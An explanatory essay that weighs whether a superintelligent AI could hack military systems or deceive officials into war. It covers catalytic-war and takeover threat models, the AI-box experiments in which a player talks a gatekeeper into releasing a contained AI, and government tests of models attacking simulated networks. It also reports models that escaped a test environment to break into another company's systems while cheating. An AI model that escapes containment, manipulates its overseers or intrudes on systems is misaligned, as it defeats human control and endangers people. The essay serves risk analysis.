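# Could a Superintelligent AI Hack Military Systems or Manipulate People into War? The Argument and the Evidence

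## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Accounts of how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe often include a war. In them, a superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) sets states against each other. It either breaks into the computers that armed forces rely on or deceives the people who command those forces. Novelists and film-makers used the idea long before anyone had built a capable AI model. Journalists and legislators took it up in the summer of 2026, after the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

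The simpler claim is that a superintelligent AI could hack military systems. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) quotes the engineer Jacob Coxon, who warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and writes about large-scale risks, is slightly more cautious, saying that a very advanced AI seems likely to be able to "systematically hack almost any system on Earth". Its article lists seven ways an AI might gain power and mentions military computers only in a parenthesis, as one example of how hacking might lead to destructive capacity. Coxon was forecasting, and 80,000 Hours was extrapolating from what human hackers have already done. Neither based the claim on measurements of military systems.

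Elon Musk gave an early statement of the deception version in July 2017, when he told a meeting of US governors that AI systems "could start a war by doing fake news and spoofing email accounts", as Morris reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (2017). Three years earlier, Stephen Hawking and several fellow scientists had imagined AI "out-manipulating human leaders", as quoted in TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*.

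In practice, people often combine the two versions. Musk went on to describe a hypothetical AI that uses both hacking and disinformation to trigger a war and so raise the value of its defence investments. The reading guide *Superintelligence 8* lists hacking and social manipulation among the "superpowers" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes to a superintelligence. In September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio named security breaches and the manipulation of human behaviour as threats from autonomous AI, in AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

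Musk also suggested in September 2017 that an AI, rather than a country's leaders, might start a war (Fortune, 2017). That sounds like a machine to which a government has already given some authority over its weapons, as in the film *WarGames*. Such a machine would not need to hack anything or manipulate anyone, so this scenario falls outside the claim.

### Who or what is doing it

"AI starts a war" can mean that an AI acts on its own goals, that people use an AI as a tool, or that people act on an AI's unintentional mistake. Public arguments easily mix these situations. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion piece, warns in a single sentence of AI systems "going rogue or being operated by bad actors", although the two would require different evidence and remedies.

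*Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) gives the most careful recent account of what it would mean for an AI to act on its own goals. Ankit Panda, who writes on nuclear strategy, starts from an old problem in that field called catalytic war, in which a third party deliberately sets off a war between two states because it has something to gain. Earlier writers nearly always assumed the third party would be a smaller nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group, and later work that included AI mostly kept humans in charge of it. Panda adds that the third party could itself be an AI. His version depends on a system that pays for its own computing and keeps itself running without human help. He thinks such systems are getting closer but does not claim that they already exist.

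In most writing on national security, by contrast, a person is still in charge. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sorts the threats into rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. In the first two cases, a person picks the target. The paper also describes a "fog of war machine", an AI that produces elaborate deceptions to mask a state's intentions or strength. To the officers it deceived, this might look exactly like an AI acting on its own, but a government would have ordered it.

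A war could start by mistake, without a superintelligence or anyone plotting it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could help start a nuclear war by amplifying blind spots in human judgement, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry invents disasters while neglecting a real scare between nuclear powers. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), which reports experts' estimates, lists poor decisions that people make because of AI errors or misinformation as a separate category of risk.

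The claim itself is about an AI acting on its own goals, so evidence from the other situations is only partly relevant. When a criminal breaks into a network with an AI's help, the episode shows that the model has some of the necessary skill. It is weaker evidence of what the model could do alone, because the criminal may have chosen the victim, paid the bills and helped the model whenever it got stuck. When an AI's mistake alarms a military headquarters, outsiders learn something about how officials handle false information, but not whether an AI could plant a false belief on purpose. Deliberate deception might work better than an accident, since a deceiver can fit the story to the listener, or worse, since the deceiver has to keep the story believable once people start to check it.

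### Ability and inclination

An AI's ability to start a war is separate from its inclination to try, because how well a system achieves results does not determine which results it works towards. Some writers nevertheless infer inclination from intelligence. Klare, for example, describes superintelligent AI as having "its own aspirations and preferences" and owing no loyalty to the people who made it. This may turn out to be true of some systems, but it does not follow from their being capable. A chess program that beats every grandmaster still does nothing until someone starts a game. A superintelligence could in principle be able to break into a missile base and never do it, either because its training gave it no goal that a break-in would serve or because it reliably followed instructions not to.

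A lack of hostility is not much of a safeguard either. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. By Klare's account, OpenAI had been testing the models in complex cyberattacks inside a closed environment, and they got out. Nobody had told them to attack another company. According to The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), they did it in order to cheat. So they did harm in pursuit of a minor goal, without any malice towards Hugging Face. Musk's imaginary investor similarly wants money and uses war as a means to get it. Panda argues more generally that a reasonably well-behaved AI should not have nuclear war among its goals, but that more mundane goals, such as getting computing power, could still have terrible results.

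### The vocabulary

Definitions of superintelligence vary. Hendrycks and colleagues mean AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", which Hendrycks described to The Washington Times (2025) as "smarter than all people at basically all things". Klare also includes models that only match human intelligence. The stricter definition is the useful one for judging the war claim. A pocket calculator is not superintelligent, because it outperforms people only at arithmetic.

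An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line (a text window for typing instructions to a computer). If asked to book a flight to Lisbon, an agent opens the airline's website, compares fares and buys a ticket, while a chatbot without tools can only explain how to do it.

The remaining terms come mostly from computer security, and an office building is enough to explain several of them. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, hardware or procedure that lets someone do what the system should forbid. A back door whose latch looks shut but does not catch is a vulnerability, and so is a receptionist's habit of waving through anyone who carries a parcel. Software has a great many. (80,000 Hours cites US government figures for 2021 of over 8,000 reported flaws and also of 50 a day, which do not match, since 50 a day would come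 to about 18,000. Either way there is no shortage.)

If the burglar knows about the faulty latch and the landlord does not, the fault is a *zero-day*, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. The name refers to the number of days they have had to repair it. An *exploit* is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, such as a reliable way to open the door with the faulty latch. The distinction matters when reading test results, because a model may be good at finding vulnerabilities and still fail to produce working exploits.

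A *hardened target* is a system that its owners have deliberately built, configured and monitored to resist skilled attackers. Success against ordinary office networks is limited evidence that an attacker could breach a hardened target. An *air gap* is the physical separation of a computer or network from the internet and other outside networks. 80,000 Hours points to Stuxnet, the malicious program that in 2010 destroyed Iranian centrifuges (machines for enriching uranium) although they had no connection to the internet. This case shows that an air gap can fail, but not how often that happens or how much effort it takes.

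*Social engineering* means deceiving people into granting access or taking an action. For example, a caller might pretend to be from the bank and ask for a security code. The technique applies to both versions of the claim, since someone can use the same lie to get into a computer system or to mislead an official.

*Nuclear command and control* is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to warn, order and restrain its nuclear forces. Because much of this system consists of people and their habits, it is misleading to picture "hacking the nuclear arsenal" as breaking into a single computer with a single password.

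### Five steps from skill to catastrophe

For an AI to cause a catastrophic war in either way, five things have to go right for it, or wrong for everyone else.

| Step | If the AI breaks in | If the AI deceives |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | It can find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems | It can make experienced people believe something false |
| Access | It can reach the particular military system, including across any air gap | It can reach the officials who matter, through a channel they trust |
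| Effect | The intrusion changes what the system does or what it shows its operators | The officials act on the false belief |
| Escalation | A government responds with force and the crisis grows into a war | The same |
| Scale of harm | The war is as destructive as the catastrophe accounts suppose | The same |

The chance of the whole sequence is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Five steps at 90 per cent each give about 59 per cent, and five at 50 per cent each give about 3 per cent. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, and they describe a single attempt. An AI that could try many times without discovery would have better odds. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that any one scenario is necessarily less likely than the overall risk. Equally, a weak step in the war scenario does not reduce the other dangers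 of AI.

Much of the disagreement is about which steps in the table intelligence alone could accomplish. Assuming a superintelligence already assumes most of the skill step. The later steps also depend on wiring, military procedure and how frightened governments behave, which intelligence does not obviously settle. A reader who commented on 80,000 Hours' article thinks that stories of rapid takeover treat the AI as nearly omniscient. Nobody has data on subjugating all of humanity at once, the commenter argues, so even a very intelligent system would make mistakes. In Panda's essay, by contrast, the AI may never need to touch nuclear systems. That would make the access step much easier than breaking into hardened bunkers, and the argument would then depend mostly on the escalation step.

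Other sceptics reject the conclusion more flatly. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* holds that AI will not start a nuclear war "anytime soon". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, says in Ortutay and Chan's *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water" and that they help the AI companies recruit. His opinion carries some weight because he assesses attackers for a living. But a recruiting motive is not evidence about whether the arguments are true, and he does not say in the remark which step he thinks fails.

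### The position in late 2026

The skill step is no longer hypothetical for ordinary computer systems, since the strongest models can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. Critical is the most dangerous rating on OpenAI's own scale, though failing to rule out an ability is a weaker finding than demonstrating it. In September, it was reported that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers, and the Straits Times piece treats the hack as a reason for Washington and Beijing to agree on limits. *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026) calls the recent incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI, but none of this evidence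 shows a model breaking into a weapons system.

No public system is generally recognized as a superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios for *Here's how AI could kill us all* that models are becoming superhuman "in many of their capabilities", which falls some way short of being superhuman in nearly all of them. The article also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, published before the summer's break-ins, which concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, a rogue AI would still have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting being shut down.

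The break-in version of the claim does not require a superintelligence. A model would satisfy the skill step if it were better than any human team at getting into defended networks, even if it were mediocre at law and bad at poetry.

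## The argument from superior intelligence to hacking and persuasion

Most writers on AI catastrophe don't start from an AI that is superhuman only at hacking. They begin with general intelligence and infer the particular skills from it, persuasion included. Authors word the argument differently, but it usually comes down to something like this:

1. Hacking and persuasion are cognitive skills, so success at them depends mostly on knowledge, reasoning and practice.
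2. People with modest resources already succeed at both.
3. A superintelligence would be far better at both than any person.
4. It could reach the computers and the people that matter.
5. Therefore a superintelligence could break into important systems, and could get important people to act on false beliefs.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion stops short of a war, because it leaves open how a frightened government would respond.

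### Superpowers, chess and the Aztecs

The best-known version of the argument is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists what he called cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) summarises the list as running from strategic planning and forecasting to manipulation, persuasion, hacking and the design of new technology. Bostrom also described how an AI might use each power. For example, it might hack systems to steal money and computing power or hijack military robots, and it might manipulate people to recruit human helpers or persuade a state to take some course of action.

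Bostrom argued that an AI good enough at improving AI could use that skill to acquire the others on the list, so it would not need to start with all of them. This makes the argument hard to refute by testing, since a model that lies badly in a test may not have improved itself yet. The argument also depends heavily on a prediction about self-improvement, and someone who doubts that prediction can accept everything Bostrom says about hacking and still not be very worried.

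Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restate the argument much more confidently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They don't think anyone should expect to name the method in advance. A beginner playing a top chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. An Aztec watching the first Spanish ships arrive could not have predicted guns. So pointing out that nobody can explain exactly how an AI would fool a president doesn't rebut their argument.

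People can sometimes be sure of an outcome without knowing the route, as when a much stronger chess player faces a weaker one, but in chess both players start with the same pieces. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* estimates that the best programs can now give top human players a head start of about 2.4 pawns. A queen is worth at least eight pawns, so on that estimate a grandmaster should beat a program that plays without its queen, however much better the program is at chess. An AI's starting position in a conflict can't be inferred from its intelligence either. An AI that runs on somebody else's servers and has to get past an army's guards and networks may start with a bigger disadvantage than a missing queen, while one whose software already runs half the country may start with a large advantage.

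The Aztec comparison has a similar weakness. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, attributes the fall of the Aztecs to smallpox, which has no intelligence (*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, 2021).

### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky had tried much earlier to support the persuasion half of the argument with a demonstration. In 2002, some people he debated online thought a superintelligence would be safe if its makers kept it on a sealed computer and let it communicate only by text, because its guard could just refuse to let it out. Yudkowsky thought the guard would give in, and he offered to play the AI himself.

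The two players exchanged typed messages for at least two hours. The person in the guard's role, the "gatekeeper", had to keep reading and replying but could refuse to open the box for any reason or none. The AI player could not offer real-world rewards such as money. The AI player won if the gatekeeper freely agreed to let the AI out. Both sides promised to publish only the result.

The first two gatekeepers had been sure that nothing would persuade them, but both let Yudkowsky out. He later reported playing three more games, with thousands of dollars at stake, winning one and losing two before he stopped.

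Three wins out of five is remarkable for a game in which the other side only has to keep saying no. The argument is that if a clever human can do this, a superintelligence certainly could. At the very least, the games suggest that being unable to imagine what an AI could say to persuade you isn't much protection.

They are poor evidence for anything more precise, in large part because the transcripts are secret. Without them, nobody can tell whether the gatekeepers gave way to something that would also move a real guard, or to something that only made sense inside a game, such as the idea that losing would teach the public a useful lesson about AI. Nobody else can repeat the conversation with a soldier or a civil servant whose job depends on refusing. The gatekeepers were volunteers who already found the subject interesting, and nothing terrible would happen if they lost. There were also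 only five games, and three successes in five are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

### What can be checked and what has to be assumed

From what we can observe, hacking is mostly a cognitive skill. Intruders work at a keyboard, often from another continent, and AI models already find and exploit previously unknown flaws in ordinary software. Persuasion is less purely cognitive. A defence minister believes the chief of staff partly because of the argument and partly because they have worked together for twenty years. Intelligence can't give an AI that shared history, although it might help the AI impersonate someone who has it.

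People with modest resources commit fraud and break into computers every day. This is strong evidence that some targets fall to ordinary attackers, but much weaker evidence for what writers infer from it, that any given target would fall to a good enough attacker. Criminals can usually pick their victims. A fraudster who writes to 100,000 people and fools 50 of them can still profit, with a success rate of 0.05 per cent. An AI trying to start a particular war would have to fool a few particular people, who have staff and several other sources of information, or get into one particular system. Stuxnet did reach a specific, well-guarded target, but its makers are widely thought to have been governments, which had far more than modest resources.

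Whether an AI could reach its targets is also a factual question, and the answer differs for each base and official. An engineer with the right clearance could check a base's cables. Outsiders mostly can't, because armed forces keep such arrangements secret, so public argument tends to rely on general impressions. People are probably easier to reach than isolated computers, since officials read messages and follow the news. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that logins and identity checks could keep even a very persuasive AI from reaching the people it is trying to persuade.

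The remaining premise is that a superintelligence would be far better than people at both hacking and persuasion. This is partly true by definition, but the definition doesn't specify how much better it would be, or how much the extra skill would change the result. No superintelligence exists to test. Researchers can measure today's models and extrapolate from their scores, but the argument depends on the trend continuing well beyond any system anyone has examined.

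Many experts accept the argument that superior intelligence would bring overwhelming power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One expects the first state or company with a superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everybody else. Another expects humanity to lose control of the superintelligence, with extinction or permanent disempowerment as the likely result. Both think a superintelligence could defeat any human defence, though they disagree about whether people could stay in charge of it. The third camp expects AI to take over a great deal of human work without overturning the economic and military order. This camp doubts that great ability leads to unlimited power, although some of its members expect nearly all jobs to go.

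### Whether some tasks have a ceiling

Two competent adults who play noughts and crosses will draw every time. A superintelligence would also draw against either of them, because competent adults already play the game perfectly.

A lack of information, luck or physical access may limit what an attacker can do, and greater intelligence doesn't automatically supply any of them. If a flawless lock opens only to a random forty-digit number, a superintelligence that hasn't seen the number can't guess it any better than anyone else. It might work out who wrote the number down, but that is a different problem from guessing it. It also can't reliably predict a fair coin toss. And if a setting can be changed only by turning a key in a bunker, someone has to be there to turn it.

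In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people (especially teams using simple software tools) at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They accept that AI easily beats people at chess, where speed of calculation matters so much, but they think relatively few real-world tasks are like that. In many others, they argue, chance produces an "irreducible error", and people already perform close to the limit this sets.

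The prediction has held for forecasting so far, though narrowly. Astral Codex Ten puts the best AI forecasters at about 30 on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, professional human forecasters at about 35, and the best human team between 40 and 50. The disagreement is about whether AI will go on to far surpass people. Daniel Reeves and his co-authors found in 2010 that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat simple statistical formulas by only 3 to 6 per cent on sports results and film takings, so perhaps most of the remaining uncertainty is chance. The reply is that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues work hard to match their teams evenly, and that forecasters of world events have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the sports figures suggest is possible. Astral Codex Ten gives roughly 70 per cent odds that AI will end up far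 ahead of the best people.

Even an AI that was far better than people at forecasting might have only a modest advantage in practice. If betting markets gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that was going to happen, AI forecasters would on average give it 54, 56 or 62 per cent, according to three rough projections of how good they could become. An AI planning to start a war would have to predict how several governments would react to something unprecedented, and with forecasts that uncertain, a long plan would be risky. But the AI could adjust its plan as events unfolded, which is much easier than predicting everything at the outset.

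Recent evidence on persuasion counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, though perhaps less than their critics think. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to them, treats the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI out-persuaded expert humans on political opinions (though not when it had to write at human speed and length) and on donations of up to £1. But Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that they would not count tests of that sort. Their prediction was about persuading people to harm themselves, and it is still untested. Changing one's mind about a policy does no such harm, and people often give to charity without any AI asking them to. A general who wrongly orders an attack risks his career and his country, so he is much closer to the case they had in mind than a survey volunteer is.

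Narayanan and Kapoor's argument should be applied here with caution, for two reasons. They explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, partly because so much of it is secret. Also, someone who deceives an official doesn't ask him to act against his interests as he sees them. A general who believes that missiles are on the way may think firing first is the only way to save his country. Any ceiling on persuasion may therefore be lower for asking people to ruin themselves than for convincing them that an enemy is about to attack.

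They did not list hacking, and it would have been a bad candidate. A program with no relevant flaw is safe from any hacker, however intelligent, so hacking ability has a ceiling in principle. But the strongest models keep finding flaws that human experts had missed, which means the experts had not reached that ceiling.

Kapoor and Narayanan's more recent writing focuses less on limits to AI's abilities and more on delays in its effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the slow pace of change in people and organisations will limit its effects more than any lack of ability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and its performance on open-ended ones such as original research, where expert reviewers flatly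 rejected papers written by AI agents. If the gap is real, it supports the claim about hacking more than the claim about persuasion. An intruder can practise on copies of the software and usually finds out at once whether an exploit worked, but an AI trying to persuade a prime minister can't practise on copies of that person.

### What a mind is connected to

Sotos objects to this framing of the problem. He divides any dangerous thing into a central system, which thinks, and peripheral systems, through which it acts on the world. A superintelligence with no peripheral systems is like a fully paralysed patient who is awake but can't speak or move, and it harms nobody. Stalin's brain was not superintelligent, Sotos notes, but it was connected to the Soviet security apparatus, and a million people died in two years, which the same brain could not have brought about in Switzerland. On this view,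 the danger lies in the weapons and networks, which already exist and which people control.

Much of this seems right, and it explains why the premise about reaching the targets deserves as much attention as the premise about intelligence. Sotos also disputes the common view that defending against a superintelligence is hopeless. Even a brilliant plan may need some physical thing that doesn't exist yet, which gives people time to act while the AI waits for it. Strengthening the peripheral systems would help against human attackers in any case.

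The objection is weaker against persuasion. Sotos counts words as a peripheral system because they can change the world, and he mentions the pamphlet *Common Sense*, which helped to start the American Revolution. Any AI that talks to people is therefore connected to one, and companies build chatbots to talk to people. Even if a government cut the cable to a missile base, its ministers could still ask an AI for advice.

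Sotos then tries to calculate how little a superintelligence would matter. If 3,000 people could each end civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year, the median time until one of them did it would be 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that was as likely to do it as any one of them would shorten the median by 28 days.

That result depends on treating the AI as person number 3,001. Sotos also considers a much more murderous machine, with a 5 per cent chance per year, and calculates that it would be equivalent to adding about 50,000 people. This doesn't trouble him, because he expects that many dangerous people to exist before any such machine does. But adding the 50,000 to the 3,000 in his formula lowers the median from 231 years to about 13. The machine is unimportant only if it is fairly harmless, or if people have already made the world about as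 dangerous as it can be by the time it arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and think it is easier to keep power away from capable systems than to make powerful systems behave well. A later guide to their views in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds that many of the limits on an AI lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees. It predicts that a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce models so capable that claims about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

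It is hard to see how current evidence could settle this. Self-improvement alone would not connect an AI to the computers in an isolated bunker, but it might produce an AI that could persuade someone to carry a laptop in. The bunker's isolation would then be only as reliable as the person enforcing it.

### Every step, or any route

People who find the war scenario far-fetched often point out, correctly, that many things have to go right for the AI, which lowers the probability. Those who find it frightening are also right that the AI could try in many different ways, which raises it.

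*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) shows how both can fit into one fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power plant might fail. The disaster goes at the top and its possible causes go underneath, connected by logic gates. An AND gate means that all the causes below it have to happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

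Near the top of the tree are six conditions that must all hold for the catastrophe to happen. It must be possible for an AI to improve itself into a superintelligence, and someone must build the AI that starts the process. Containment must fail, and so must human efforts to give the AI safe goals. The AI must also not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it. Further down, the tree lists alternative routes to some of these conditions. For example, containment can fail because nobody set any up or because the AI got out, and one way of getting out, taken from Bostrom, is persuading or tricking the gatekeeper. Each added condition lowers the total probability of catastrophe and each added route raises it, so the risk looks smaller from the top of the tree alone than from the bottom alone.

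Barrett and Baum label some of the gates in their tree "AND/OR?" because they don't know whether one failed safety measure would be enough or several would have to fail together. Their wording is also inconsistent at one point. They write that containment fails if limits on the AI's growth fail *or* if measures to hold a finished superintelligence fail, and then restate this in a way that requires both. If each failure had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of containment failing would be 19 per cent with "or" and 1 per cent with "and". Barrett and Baum wisely put no probabilities in the tree, since nobody knew them.

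The strength of the war claim depends heavily on whether the routes share steps. If each of the five steps from skill to scale of harm has a 50 per cent chance, one route has about a 3 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Ten completely separate routes would have about a 27 per cent chance between them, and a hundred about 96 per cent. But every route has the same last two steps, because however an AI started the crisis, a government would have to respond with force and the war would have to become a catastrophe. If those two steps come out the same way whatever the route, ten routes give about an 18 per cent chance, and no number of routes can give more than 25 per cent. Finding more routes therefore raises the chance of catastrophe by less than the calculation for separate routes suggests, unless the AI can also influence the later steps.

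### Trying again

The same reasoning applies when an AI tries one method repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts works is then 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. This arithmetic is behind the common remark that defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

Now suppose that half of all possible worlds have a barrier that no attempt can pass, such as a missing connection. In the other half, each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success. Somebody who doesn't know which kind of world this is will still put the chance that any single attempt succeeds at 1 per cent. But the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is only about 50 per cent, and another 3,000 attempts would hardly raise it, because 300 are already nearly certain to produce a success if there is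 no barrier.

The risk of being caught also limits what an attacker can achieve by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working and a 4 per cent chance of getting the attacker caught and stopped for good, the attacker has only about a one in five chance of ever succeeding, even if it is willing to keep trying indefinitely.

So a claim that an AI "could just keep trying" depends on why the attempts fail. If they fail only by bad luck, the next is as likely to succeed as the last, but each failure also makes it more likely that something is blocking them all. In the example with the barrier, 100 failures would raise the probability of a barrier from 50 to about 88 per cent. Defenders who test a system with today's models get similar evidence, but only about attackers who would fail for the same reason. A missing cable would also stop a superintelligence, at least until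 it found someone to plug one in. If the models failed because they reasoned badly, their failures are little evidence that the system would stop an attacker that reasons well.

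## What tests show about AI hacking ability

Hacking skill is the easiest part of the war claim to test, because researchers can have a model attack a computer system and see whether it gets in. They use puzzles, simulated networks, collections of known flaws that a model has to turn into exploits, and real software with no planted flaws. Each kind of test leaves out some of the difficulties a real intruder faces. The best models now do so well on the easier kinds that only the harder ones show differences between them.

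In nearly all these tests, the testers tell the model to attack, and they often switch off the safeguards that would make the public version refuse. The results are therefore evidence of a model's ability to hack, but not of its inclination to do so.

### Puzzles, and how fast models get through longer ones

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the tester hides a piece of text (the "flag") inside a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to find and exploit the flaw to read it. Human hackers also compete at puzzles like these. The puzzles are cheap to run and easy to mark, since the model either produces the flag or doesn't.

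The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, has been giving AI models tests of this sort since 2023. No model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic announced that model in April 2026 and initially shared it only with selected organisations. Later results from the institute, reported in dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, put Mythos Preview at 68.6 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4 per cent. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8 points between the two models, so this test is not much use for ranking them.

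Every puzzle is built with a solution, but a real intruder may spend weeks on a system that has no usable flaw and can't be sure when to give up. Puzzles also test one skill at a time. The institute points out that a real attack requires linking dozens of steps across many machines, which can take human experts days or weeks.

The institute also uses its puzzles to estimate how quickly models are improving. It records how long a human expert takes on each puzzle, or asks experts to estimate the time. It then calculates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in expert working time, at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes. The expert's time is used to measure how hard a task is, and the model itself may take more or less time.

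In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, as it explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the older estimate implies 8-fold growth and the newer one about 34-fold. A model family that started with a time horizon of 16 minutes would reach about two hours in that time on the older estimate and about nine hours on the newer one.

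The newer estimate is fairly stable: leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But over two years, doubling every 5.0 months produces 28-fold growth, while doubling every 4.1 months produces 58-fold growth. The human timings are another source of error, because the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

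Then the puzzles became too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, which the institute considers low. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under that limit, and solved the sixth without it. Both models were well above either trend, but nobody can say how far above, because the test has no harder puzzles.

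Results outside hacking give some support to the faster estimate. The institute calculates from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the time horizon for ordinary software engineering has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. The institute warns against treating its own curve as a prediction, and it does not know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 began a faster trend or were a one-off jump. The trend also does not show when a model could break into a defended network, because none of the puzzles contains one.

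### Simulated networks

Cyber ranges are meant to fill part of this gap. The institute's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute thinks a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, luck could explain the improvement, but the later version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

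Cooling Tower is more relevant to the war claim than its score suggests, because it includes operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed this test, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure doesn't show whether it could attack machinery.

These results are impressive, but the conditions were easy. Both networks were small, with no security staff watching and no defensive software running. The institute gave the model its initial access and did not penalize it for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

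In December 2026 the institute published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. It had built the range as part of a series of harder ones, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers had worked through the likely threats to the network, put the design through a security review, and planted no way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer" than it did.

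OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, completed it in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute has so far published results on this range only for OpenAI's models, but it plans to test other companies' models.

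*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the models found routes the institute's staff had not intended to be there. This largely answers the objection that the models in earlier tests found only what somebody had left for them to find. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by calling on organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

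But there are still reasons for caution. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Again, no security team was watching the network, so EconoTimes is too generous in calling it hardened. All 12 attempts were also on the same network, which the model can get into reliably. To estimate what share of well-built networks it could get into, the institute would need to test it on many different ones.

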